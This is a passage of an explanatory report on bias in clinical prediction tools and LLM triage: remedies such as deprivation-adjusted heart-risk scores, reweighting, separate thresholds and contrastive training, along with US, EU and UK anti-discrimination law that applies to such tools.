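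The Pittsburgh lottery favoured patients from deprived areas, as its designers intended. Only 125 of the 450 people drawn received the drug, but uptake was almost the same in deprived areas (27.5%) as elsewhere (27.9%), so 2.0% of all eligible patients from deprived areas got it, compared with 1.0% of the others. The hospital had also opened 22 infusion centres and arranged transport, which may explain the similar uptake. McCreary and colleagues do not report whether the drug prevented more illness than it would have under an unweighted lottery. The hospital eventually offered the drug to everyone in the category.

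The results by race were worse. State guidelines did not allow the hospital to consider race directly, but 44.6% of eligible Black patients lived in deprived areas, compared with 14.5% of White patients. The extra entries therefore raised the Black share of those drawn to 9.1%, from an expected 7.1%. Three of the 41 Black patients drawn received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 White patients. Staff reached a smaller share of the Black patients by phone, a smaller share of those they reached agreed, and a larger share were ineligible, for instance because they already had COVID-19. About 0.4% of eligible Black patients and 1.2% of eligible White patients received a dose.

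## Remedies and how well they worked

A remedy for bias works only if it addresses the cause of the gap. The care-management score trained on cost needed a new target, and more records would not have helped. Other gaps may arise because a score leaves out something that raises a patient's risk, a single threshold divides two groups unevenly, or an LLM reacts to a word irrelevant to the case.

### Deleting group information

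The simplest remedy is to remove race, sex or income from the data, but this often fails because other details carry the same information. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, trained four models to predict which patients would drop out of treatment for opioid addiction. The models wrongly flagged Black patients as likely dropouts much more often than White patients. When the team retrained the models without the group labels, accuracy hardly changed and the gaps remained. The data still included employment, education and type of drug use, which differed between the Black and White patients the models had wrongly flagged.

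Removing a variable from a model can also make its predictions worse. One diabetes model underestimated Asian patients' risk once it ignored ethnicity, and heart disease scores long underestimated poorer patients' risk because they ignored poverty.

### Adding deprivation to heart-disease scores

A cardiovascular risk score estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors offer statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk is above a threshold. Most scores use age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, so two people who match on these get the same score, even if one lives in a poor area where people with that profile have more heart attacks. *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* recounts criticism that the Framingham score, an older American one, underestimates risk in less affluent populations and overestimates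 it in affluent ones.

Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, measured this error in 15,506 Scottish adults who had no cardiovascular disease at the start. They compared a Scottish score that includes area deprivation (ASSIGN) with a European and an American score that do not (SCORE2 and the Pooled Cohort Equations). Before comparing them, they adjusted each score to the overall rate of events in the cohort. These are the ten-year risks:

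| Score | Most deprived: predicted | Most deprived: observed | Least deprived: predicted | Least deprived: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE2 | 4.63% | 6.43% | 4.72% | 3.97% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 4.66% | 6.69% | 4.85% | 4.22% |
| ASSIGN | 8.39% | 9.13% | 6.45% | 6.21% |

SCORE2 put the most deprived people at slightly lower risk than the least deprived, probably because they were younger on average. In fact they had about 60% more events. ASSIGN's remaining errors were small enough to be chance. (Its percentages are higher because it counts more kinds of event.)

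The adjustment to the cohort matters because ASSIGN's original version predicted about twice as many events as occurred. It was based on data from the 1980s, when heart disease was more common. Including deprivation corrected the difference between rich and poor areas, but a score also needs updating as disease rates change.

In Britain, the QRISK score has included area deprivation since 2007. Kimenai and colleagues did not test QRISK, but they cite a study of 2.29 million patients in which its second version was more accurate than the Framingham score. The American Heart Association developed the US equivalent, PREVENT, in 2023. Its equations leave out race, which the Pooled Cohort Equations had used, and can include a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code. The index is optional, according to the association's *PREVENT FAQs*, so a doctor who leaves it blank gets a score that does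 not adjust for poverty.

Even with the index, the adjustment is modest. In *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated scores for an average 50-year-old. From the least to the most deprived tenth of areas, predicted risk rose from 1.6% to 2.0% for a woman (a 25% increase) and from 2.5% to 3.3% for a man (a 32% increase). In Scotland, the ratio of observed to predicted risk under SCORE2 was 65% higher in the most deprived group than in the least deprived. The countries and outcomes differ, so this doesn't prove that PREVENT adjusts too little, but it is a reason to check. The adjustment may be small because a ZIP code is too large an area to describe its residents' circumstances well.

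PREVENT also changed who qualifies for statins. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) applied it to primary care patients in Nashville, almost all of whom had a deprivation score. Among 36,430 patients not taking statins, the number above the usual 7.5% risk threshold fell from 9,541 under the Pooled Cohort Equations to 2,079 under PREVENT, a drop of 78% overall and 81% among Black patients. Adding the deprivation index narrowed the racial difference in scores, but it did so by lowering the scores of patients who were not Black.

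Whether this harms anyone depends on which score predicts risk more accurately. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* that PREVENT was significantly better calibrated than the Pooled Cohort Equations in data representing 172.9 million Americans. On that evidence, many of the patients who lost eligibility had never been at high risk. However, Wright and colleagues cite an evaluation in a different cohort in which PREVENT underestimated risk in White, Black and Hispanic people.

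Doctors can offset PREVENT's lower risk scores by lowering the threshold for treatment. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* adopts PREVENT for decisions on preventive treatment, and Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* gives a rationale for starting treatment at risks as low as 3%. In Nashville, a 3% threshold would make 33% more White patients and 5% fewer Black patients eligible than the old score did at 7.5%. Lowering the threshold can therefore restore the overall number of eligible patients while widening the gap between groups.

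Some evidence also suggests that adding social information to risk scores helps little. Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, followed 1,998 adults in Baltimore. Unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of employed people with the same PREVENT score. Yet adding unemployment to the score only slightly improved how well it ranked people by risk, and the improvement could be due to chance. Only 55 people died of cardiovascular disease, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain. Nearly half of the unemployed participants were out of work because of disability or illness, so unemployment may partly have measured health.

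This remedy should be judged by whether it corrects scores that are too low, not by how well it ranks people. In Scotland, all three scores ranked people well within each deprivation group, but two of them gave everyone in poor areas too low a number. That error matters because doctors compare the number with a fixed threshold.

Adding group information to a risk score benefits a group when its members have a higher risk that the other data miss and patients with higher scores get more help. If patients with high scores were refused help instead, adding a measure of deprivation would make the score more accurate but exclude more poor people.

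### Reweighting, constraints and separate thresholds

Other remedies are designed to equalize error rates between groups directly. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues compared three of them on 366,825 US episodes of outpatient treatment with methadone, buprenorphine or naltrexone between 2015 and 2019. A clinic could use a model built on such data to decide who gets appointment reminders, help with transport or a peer coach. The study compared groups by race, ethnicity, age and sex, but reported no results by income or sexual orientation.

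Without any remedy, the models flagged Black patients more often than White patients, whether or not the patients went on to drop out. Among patients who stayed, the flag rate (the false positive rate) was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients, depending on the model. Among those who dropped out, it was 22 to 25 points higher. If a flag brings a reminder and a lift to the clinic, this difference favours Black patients and disadvantages the White patients whom the models miss. If staff read the flag as a sign of an unreliable patient, it disadvantages Black patients.

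The true dropout rates were much closer, at 60% for Black patients and 53% for White patients. The models were weak, and the best one ranked dropouts above other patients only 69% of the time. Weak models tend to give most people similar scores, so a small difference between groups can push much of one group over the threshold.

**Reweighting** changes how much each record counts in training. Each combination of group *a* and outcome *y* gets the weight

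w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

This is the share of records the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share it does have. Applied to all the study's records, the formula gives these weights:

| | Dropped out | Did not drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34,779 records, weight 0.90 | 23,035 records, weight 1.15 |
| White | 163,842 records, weight 1.02 | 145,169 records, weight 0.98 |

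With these weights, both groups appear to drop out 54% of the time, so the model has less reason to link race with leaving.

**A fairness constraint** limits how much a model's error rates can differ between groups. The developer sets the limit, and the software searches for the most accurate model that meets it. The software trains a model, measures the gap, gives more weight to the records that would narrow it, and trains again. The final product uses a random mixture of the models from these rounds, so two patients with identical records can get different answers.

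With **separate thresholds**, a hospital keeps the model unchanged but sets a different score for flagging patients in each group. This is the only one of the three remedies that a hospital can use on a vendor's model it cannot retrain.

The table shows the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients, in percentage points, for models predicting dropout:

| Model | No remedy | Reweighting | Constraint | Separate thresholds |
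|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not tested | 19.9 |

By this measure the remedies worked very well, except that separate thresholds did little for the neural network. This was probably because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving a threshold changed few decisions.

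The remedies that reduced bias also made some results worse. Separate thresholds usually raised the false positive rate for White patients while lowering it for Black patients, but sometimes raised it for both groups (levelling down). Reweighting by age narrowed the gap between patients over 55 and younger ones in two models but widened it in the other two, from 5.3 to 7.5 points with gradient boosting and from 4.4 to 7.4 with the neural network.

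Reweighting also trains the model as if 54% of Black patients dropped out of treatment, when 60% did, so the new scores will tend to underestimate their risk. A table of gaps doesn't show this error. Adding deprivation to a heart risk score brings its predictions closer to poor patients' actual outcomes, whereas reweighting can move a model's predictions further from what actually happens. If flagged patients are offered help, Black patients who are about to leave treatment may get less of it after the correction.

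None of the three methods can correct a poorly chosen prediction target. The study counted patients as dropouts if they stopped coming, but not if the clinic expelled them for breaking rules or if they went to jail. Even a model that predicted this outcome perfectly would not flag someone who was about to be expelled.

### Small and overlapping groups

All these methods need enough patients in each group. Although Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of records, they limited their comparison by race to Black and White patients because many other groups were too small. Reweighting gives a large weight to a rare combination of group and outcome, so a handful of unusual patients can strongly influence the model. A threshold fitted to a small group may only reflect which members happened to fall ill that year.

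Overlapping groups make thresholds harder to set because each combination has fewer patients. Two races, two ethnicities, three age bands and two sexes make 24 combinations, so a clinic with 2,000 patients would have an average of 83 in each and far fewer in the rarest. The clinic could instead set thresholds for race and age separately, but it would then have to choose between two thresholds for an older Black patient. In the opioid data, the remedies narrowed gaps across combinations such as race and age, so overlap is manageable when there are enough records.

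A further obstacle to correcting bias against sexual minorities is that most records don't include sexual orientation. Separate thresholds require the clinic to know each patient's group when it makes the decision. Reweighting and constraints need this information only during training, so a developer could train the model on patients who volunteered it. The clinic could then use the model to score other patients without asking their orientation, although patients who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

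### Training language models to ignore social details

An LLM needs another kind of remedy when its answers change in response to a phrase such as "bisexual" or "low-income". *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents EquityGuard, a method that uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar inputs in similar ways. The inputs here are versions of one case with different social details. If the model's internal representations of them match, its answers should match too.

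The team tested EquityGuard on two small open models. One task was to rank clinical trials by how well they suited a patient, scored from 0% to 100%, and the other was to answer medical exam questions. These are the results when the case included an LGBT+ or low-income descriptor:

| Model and descriptor | Trial-matching score, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B, LGBT+ | 57.4% → 65.6% | 26.7% → 22.1% |
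| LLaMA3 8B, low-income | 81.3% → 89.8% | 18.4% → 12.7% |
| Mistral v0.3, LGBT+ | 66.9% → 63.3% | 27.8% → 24.6% |
| Mistral v0.3, low-income | 73.4% → 56.7% | 19.8% → 14.2% |

With EquityGuard, LLaMA3 and Mistral both answered more questions correctly. In trial matching, LLaMA3 improved but Mistral got worse, and Mistral's score for low-income patients fell by almost 17 points. A hospital that used this version of Mistral to find trials for low-income patients would offer them worse matches than before. Ji and colleagues present EquityGuard as promoting equitable outcomes across diverse populations, which overstates the Mistral results.

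The fall in wrong answers also doesn't directly measure a fall in bias. LLaMA3's error rate on questions without any descriptor fell from 20.6% to 19.3%. If the low-income results come from the same questions, the model was 2 points more accurate on the low-income versions than on the plain ones before training, and nearly 7 points more accurate afterwards. Training would then have made it better at these questions and less sensitive to "LGBT+", but more sensitive to "low-income". Neither task is triage, and both models are now old.

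Developers can also use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to produce the kind that reviewers prefer. To reduce bias, reviewers would choose answers that follow the clinical facts over ones that change with the patient's identity. But if they mostly reward answers that favour disadvantaged patients, the model may overcorrect. Gandhi and Balas suggested this as a possible reason why a version of GPT-5 favoured patients of lower status.

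Cheaper methods have done at least as well on triage. Wong's prompt instruction halved Gemini's ZIP-code gap, and fine-tuning a small Qwen model on nurses' triage ratings cut its share of changed ratings by two thirds. These experiments measured different things, so they do not establish which method is best. Fine-tuning seems the most promising for a hospital that has enough good triage records and checks them for the nurses' own biases.

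### Why approving each model may not be enough

Some developers now build teams of LLMs that discuss a case before deciding, hoping the models will correct one another's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. It is the audit in which twenty teams of LLMs almost always rated Black patients as more urgent.

Each team had five copies of one model. The copies rated the case independently, discussed it for two rounds, and passed their ratings to a final step that produced the team's decision. The researchers tried five models and four patterns of discussion, ranging from every copy reading all the others' answers to a chain in which each copy read only the previous copy's answer.

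The individual models would have passed a check of average accuracy, because their errors against the recorded triage levels were about equally large for Black and White versions of the cases. But in a counterfactual audit, changing the patient's race altered the triage level in 6% to 11% of cases, and the models usually rated the Black version as more urgent. The teams mostly inherited this bias from their member models, where a counterfactual audit would have found it.

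In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version of the patient a full level more urgent than the White version, while the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of discussion, those two had adopted the majority's rating, so no copy still treated the patients equally. The discussion could not have revealed the problem, because every copy in it saw the same version of the patient.

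The teams' final decisions differed slightly between Black and White patients, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level, which is equivalent to moving two to seven patients in every 100 up one level. In 13 of the 20 teams, this gap was at least as large as the one in the members' independent answers, so discussion seems to have left the bias roughly unchanged. The harm falls on the White patients who wait longer and on any Black patients who get tests they do not need. The study did not cover income or sexual orientation.

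Only one bias, by sex, appeared during discussion and not before. In the first round, teams that communicated through a central copy tended to order more imaging for men. This tendency had disappeared by the final decision, so it would not have affected anyone's care, but it shows that the members' separate answers do not fully predict how a team behaves.

Telling the final step to be fair, or removing every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the final step used triage numbers from the copies that already reflected race. Asking each copy to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 teams.

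Wang, Wang and Yang had more success when they gave each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy had access to all the others' answers, the gap between the copy given a Black patient and the one given a White patient shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, the gap grew in three of the five models. The simpler remedy of leaving race out of the case from the start eliminated the gap, with almost no change in accuracy.

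Deleting the label works here because the test cases differed by only one word, but it failed in the opioid models because real records contain many other traces of who the patient is. A hospital should therefore remove labels that have no clinical use before a case reaches any model, and then test the whole system by comparing its final decisions on matched versions of the same case.

### Results from tools in use

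These studies do not show whether a corrected tool helps patients once staff start using it. Kimenai and colleagues compared predictions with later events, but did not test whether ASSIGN led doctors to treat more people in poor areas. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues used past records and say they did not assess how their remedies would perform in clinics. The results for EquityGuard and from the LLM teams come only from test cases. In addiction medicine, the review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* identifies a deployed AI screening tool only for opioids and describes fairness evaluations as uncommon.

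A remedy that works on past data may not work in practice. In the Pittsburgh lottery, one of the few fairness interventions with results from real patients, Black patients who were selected were still much less likely than White patients to receive the drug.

A convincing trial would introduce a tool at some hospitals before others, in random order, and compare how the gap between patients changed:

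effect on the gap = change in the gap with the tool − change in the gap without it

Suppose that at the start of a trial, Medicaid patients wait 12 minutes longer than privately insured patients with equally urgent conditions. After a year, the difference is 9 minutes at hospitals with the tool and 10 minutes at the others. The tool has narrowed the gap by only one minute, because the gap also shrank by two minutes at hospitals without it. The trial would also need to record patients' health outcomes, since a hospital can equalise waiting times by making everyone wait longer.

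### Better models or better access to care

Some people think the money spent on adjusting models would do more good if it paid for clinics, transport and insurance. They argue that most of the models' faults begin with care that patients did not get, and that correcting a score does not provide that care. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than a third of adults with prescription opioid addiction ever receive treatment. Even a perfectly fair model of who will drop out of treatment would not help those who never start it. Wright and colleagues note that Black patients who qualify for statins are already much less likely than White patients to take them, so a fairer score alone would leave many untreated.

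The usual argument for correcting biased tools is that hospitals are using them now, and that changing a target or a threshold is cheaper and quicker than reforming a health system. Widening access also leaves the tool's bias in place. For example, if 300 poor and 700 better-off patients need a care manager and there are 100 places, a biased tool might give the poor patients 15 places. A fair one would give them 30, at the expense of 15 better-off patients in equal need. Doubling the number of places while keeping the biased tool would also give the poor patients 30, and nobody would lose a place, but 24% of the better-off patients would then get help, compared with 10% of the poor ones. Doubling the places and correcting the tool would help 20% of each group.

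The critics are right that adding treatment places has a larger effect than correcting a tool, because only new places increase the number of people who get help. A known fault is still worth correcting, since the people who can correct a threshold rarely decide how many clinics to fund. The objection is stronger when a hospital treats the correction as all it needs to do. If a model correctly flags a woman as likely to leave treatment because she can't get to the clinic, someone still needs to arrange her transport.

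## When unequal treatment by a clinical tool is unlawful

Hospitals sometimes have a legal duty to correct a biased tool, but unequal treatment by a tool can also be lawful. Much depends on the country and on which group the tool disadvantages.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, one the law names, such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.

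### A ZIP code and the word "gay"

A rehabilitation centre might use a score that counts a poor ZIP code against a patient. The score treats everyone from that ZIP code alike, so it isn't direct discrimination unless somebody chose ZIP codes to keep out a racial group. It could still be indirect discrimination by race. Among patients eligible for the Pittsburgh antibody lottery, for example, a penalty for living in a deprived area would have applied to Black patients about three times as often as to White patients. Where the law bans indirect discrimination, the centre would have to justify the penalty, for instance by showing that it predicts readmission and that no alternative would work as well with less harm.

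An LLM that gives a man lower priority because his notes include the word "gay" comes closer to direct discrimination. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under employment law. The Court described a test for causation that changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, as a counterfactual audit does.

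However, the patient can win a case only if the changed answer led to worse treatment, and a higher urgency rating usually helps him. It is easier to argue that an unneeded mental health referral is worse treatment. US law also generally requires intent, and perhaps nobody at the hospital knew how the word would change the model's answer. A hospital that had seen the audit and kept using the model would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

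### The US rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers any provider that takes Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024).

In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes flowcharts and formulas, so it covers printed triage charts as well as LLMs. It also covers software that insurers use to approve treatment. It excludes tools for billing, staffing or patient scheduling that are unrelated to clinical decisions, so software that double-books appointments for patients who may not come is probably outside the rule.

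Since 5 July 2024, hospitals have had to avoid discriminating through these tools. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to do two things:

- identify the tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability
- reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools

HHS's letter to hospitals, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), suggests ways to comply with the rule. Hospitals could ask vendors for a list of a tool's inputs, let staff override the tool, audit it in real use, or test whether its output varies with a patient's race or sex. HHS expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. The rule does not set a maximum gap in error rates or choose between definitions of fairness.

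One of the letter's examples is an older equation for kidney function that gave different results for "Black" and "non-Black" patients. Black patients had to have more advanced kidney failure to get the same care. A hospital could switch to an equation without race, or keep the old one and make sure Black patients do not lose referrals or places on the transplant list because of it.

The main weakness of the duty to identify tools is that it depends on their inputs. An LLM that processes whole notes will nearly always have the patient's age and sex in its input, so the duty covers it. The duty doesn't cover a score based only on ZIP code and past visits, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. DLA Piper points out that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The care-management tool trained on cost did not use race, so a hospital that checked only whether race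 was an input would have missed the bias.

The tool rule, section 92.210, is still in force after a court struck down other parts of the 2024 regulation. In a notice, HHS (2026) lists the void provisions, which do not include the tool rule, and confirms that the rest still apply.

### Sexual orientation and gender identity

Section 1557 doesn't mention sexual orientation or gender identity, so federal protection depends on whether "sex" includes them. HHS proposed in 2022 to include both, relying on *Bostock* (American Hospital Association, 2022). The 2024 rule included both.

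On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi held that HHS had exceeded its authority by including gender identity in its definition of sex discrimination. The court voided those provisions nationwide, and HHS says it cannot and will not enforce them. A transgender patient could still sue under the statute, but would have to persuade another court to read "sex" more broadly.

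The court left the rule's separate reference to sexual orientation in place, so using an LLM that undertriages gay patients could still violate the rule. This protection is not secure, because it also depends on applying an employment ruling to health care, which the Mississippi court refused to do for gender identity. The rule also protects people from discrimination because of someone they are associated with, and the court did not void that provision. If a model gave a child lower priority because her notes mentioned two mothers, her family could rely on it.

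Some transgender patients might instead claim disability protection if they have gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity differs from their sex at birth. HHS has narrowed this protection too. It proposed changing its disability regulation in December 2025, and the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that the final version weakens protection for people with the condition.

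### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Until July 2026, HHS regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned federally funded programmes from using methods that had a discriminatory effect by race, even without intent. HHS then repealed those provisions. It will still consider statistical gaps alongside other evidence when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

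Patients have been unable to sue under Title VI over disparate impact since 2001, when the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval*. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* concludes that people with these claims now have effectively no recourse under Title VI. It describes the repeal as limited to Title VI, but the Section 1557 rule refers to the Title VI regulations for some of its prohibitions, so the repeal may weaken that rule too.

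The ZIP-code penalty is therefore much harder to challenge than it was. A Black patient would need evidence that the centre chose ZIP codes because of race, and a developer who added them to improve accuracy had no such purpose. The care-management tool trained on cost would also be much harder to challenge, since nobody intended its bias.

### Why poverty is different

Income is not a protected characteristic under Section 1557 or federal civil rights law generally. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court confirmed that courts do not examine distinctions based on poverty alone as closely as distinctions based on race. A tool that gives patients fewer scans because they are poor may be unfair and bad medicine without being unlawful discrimination.

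Emergency departments are a partial exception. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (1986) requires hospitals that take Medicare to screen anyone who comes to the emergency department, and forbids them to delay screening or treatment to ask about insurance. Courts have generally read the screening requirement as a duty to screen patients with similar symptoms in the same way. An uninsured patient might therefore have a claim if a tool led staff to skip the tests they usually give for his symptoms. The Act would not help him if the hospital left him out of a care-management programme.

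A poor patient usually has to show discrimination on some ground other than income. Disability may be the most useful ground, because illness and poverty often go together. Psychiatric illness can count as a disability, and HHS treats most people with a history of addiction as protected. Some models in the UT Southwestern study gave lower priority to people with a history of psychiatric emergencies. A hospital using such a model might be discriminating by disability, whatever its patients' incomes.

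Patients can also challenge how a public programme made its decision. People on Medicaid are entitled to notice and a hearing before a state cuts their benefits, and a judge stopped the Arkansas home-care formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice. These rights can delay a bad formula or force the state to explain it, but they do not guarantee anyone enough hours of care.

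### Colorado and California

State law can protect groups that federal law leaves out. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first broad state law on discrimination by AI. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including those about health care, and it covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite, and planned to revisit it before then. A Colorado hospital should therefore check the current statute before relying on the 2024 text.

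California has a narrower law, SB 1120, which applies to insurers but not to hospitals' triage software. Since January 2025, it has required AI used to decide whether treatment is medically necessary to consider the patient's own circumstances and not rely solely on group data. The tool must not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law, and only a licensed clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

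California's older civil rights laws are more useful for triage. The Unruh Act covers businesses, and section 11135 of the Government Code covers programmes that receive state money. Both prohibit discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, so LGBTQ patients' protection under them does not depend on how federal courts define "sex". Neither makes low income a protected characteristic.

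### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk in Annex III, along with AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them.

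These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but do not apply yet. EU amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, Garrigues reports. These products include medical devices, so software that moves suspected brain bleeds up a radiologist's list may get the later date.

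EU data protection law normally restricts the use of information about health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Article 4a of the amended Act already allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

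The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, extends this permission to organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk systems, and to other kinds of AI. European data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the permission narrow, according to the National Law Review.

The test of strict necessity could cause disputes about audits by sexual orientation. A hospital that wants error rates has a good case for using real patient data, because invented patients cannot supply them. A regulator might still argue that testing an LLM with invented patients is enough. Even with permission to use real data, the hospital would still face missing records and the privacy risk. Income is not in the sensitive category, so an audit by income needs only an ordinary legal basis.

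EU directives ban discrimination based on race and sex in access to health care, but the directive on sexual orientation covers only work. If a triage tool gives a gay patient too low a priority, the patient has to rely mainly on national law, which varies, even when the bias has been detected.

### The UK Equality Act

The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects sexual minorities more clearly than US federal law or the EU directives. It covers health services and includes sexual orientation and gender reassignment among its nine protected characteristics. Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive, and a hospital generally cannot justify it unless it is based on age. A rule that indirectly discriminates is lawful only if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the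 Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. An NHS hospital that bought triage software without asking about bias could face the same criticism. Income is not a protected characteristic, but Scotland and Wales have brought into force a duty on public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage in strategic decisions.

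### Do these duties help patients?

The case for a duty to check tools is that hospitals rarely do so unprompted. Readmission models, for example, went untested for a long time. Patients cannot check the tools themselves because they see only their own scores. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* calls the US rule on these tools a strong step but notes that many tools used in health care fall outside it.

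Opponents of the US rule warned HHS that a broad definition of "tool" would increase hospitals' liability, disrupt clinical decisions and put patients' health at greater risk. Some thought the rule unnecessary because existing law already banned discrimination. The EU has accepted part of the complaint about cost, describing the compliance burden in its amending regulation as heavier than expected, partly because technical standards were late.

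The cost objection is fairly weak against the American duty, which requires only reasonable efforts. Asking a vendor for a list of inputs and running a few hundred matched cases through an LLM are both cheap. The objection is stronger against duties that require a small clinic to produce documents that don't show whether the tool is missing its patients.

A more serious objection is that these laws can discourage good corrections. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its Title VI provisions before HHS did, arguing that rules against unintended effects are hard to reconcile with the statute and the Constitution. HHS added that the rules push hospitals towards racial balancing to avoid investigation. The National Health Law Program replies, in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, that without the rules people cannot challenge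 policies that look neutral but do harm.

The care-management tool supports the second view, because comparing patients by race revealed its bias, but correcting that bias did not require sorting anyone by race.

Other corrections use the characteristic itself. Separate thresholds for Black and White patients treat two people with the same score differently because of race, which is direct discrimination on its face. The July 2026 repeal also removed a provision that let programmes give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. A hospital's lawyers could worry even about a diabetes model that includes ethnicity, although deleting that variable would make its predictions less accurate for Asian patients.

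Corrections based on poverty are legally safer because income is not a protected ground. HHS stated in 2024 that programmes may select patients by social need as long as they do not discriminate on a protected ground. A heart-risk score can therefore include area deprivation, and a hospital can give patients from poor neighbourhoods extra entries in a lottery. But the Justice Department warned in a July 2025 memo that targeting areas because of their racial makeup can be unlawful. A hospital that uses a deprivation index should record why it chose the index and what evidence links deprivation to patients' need.
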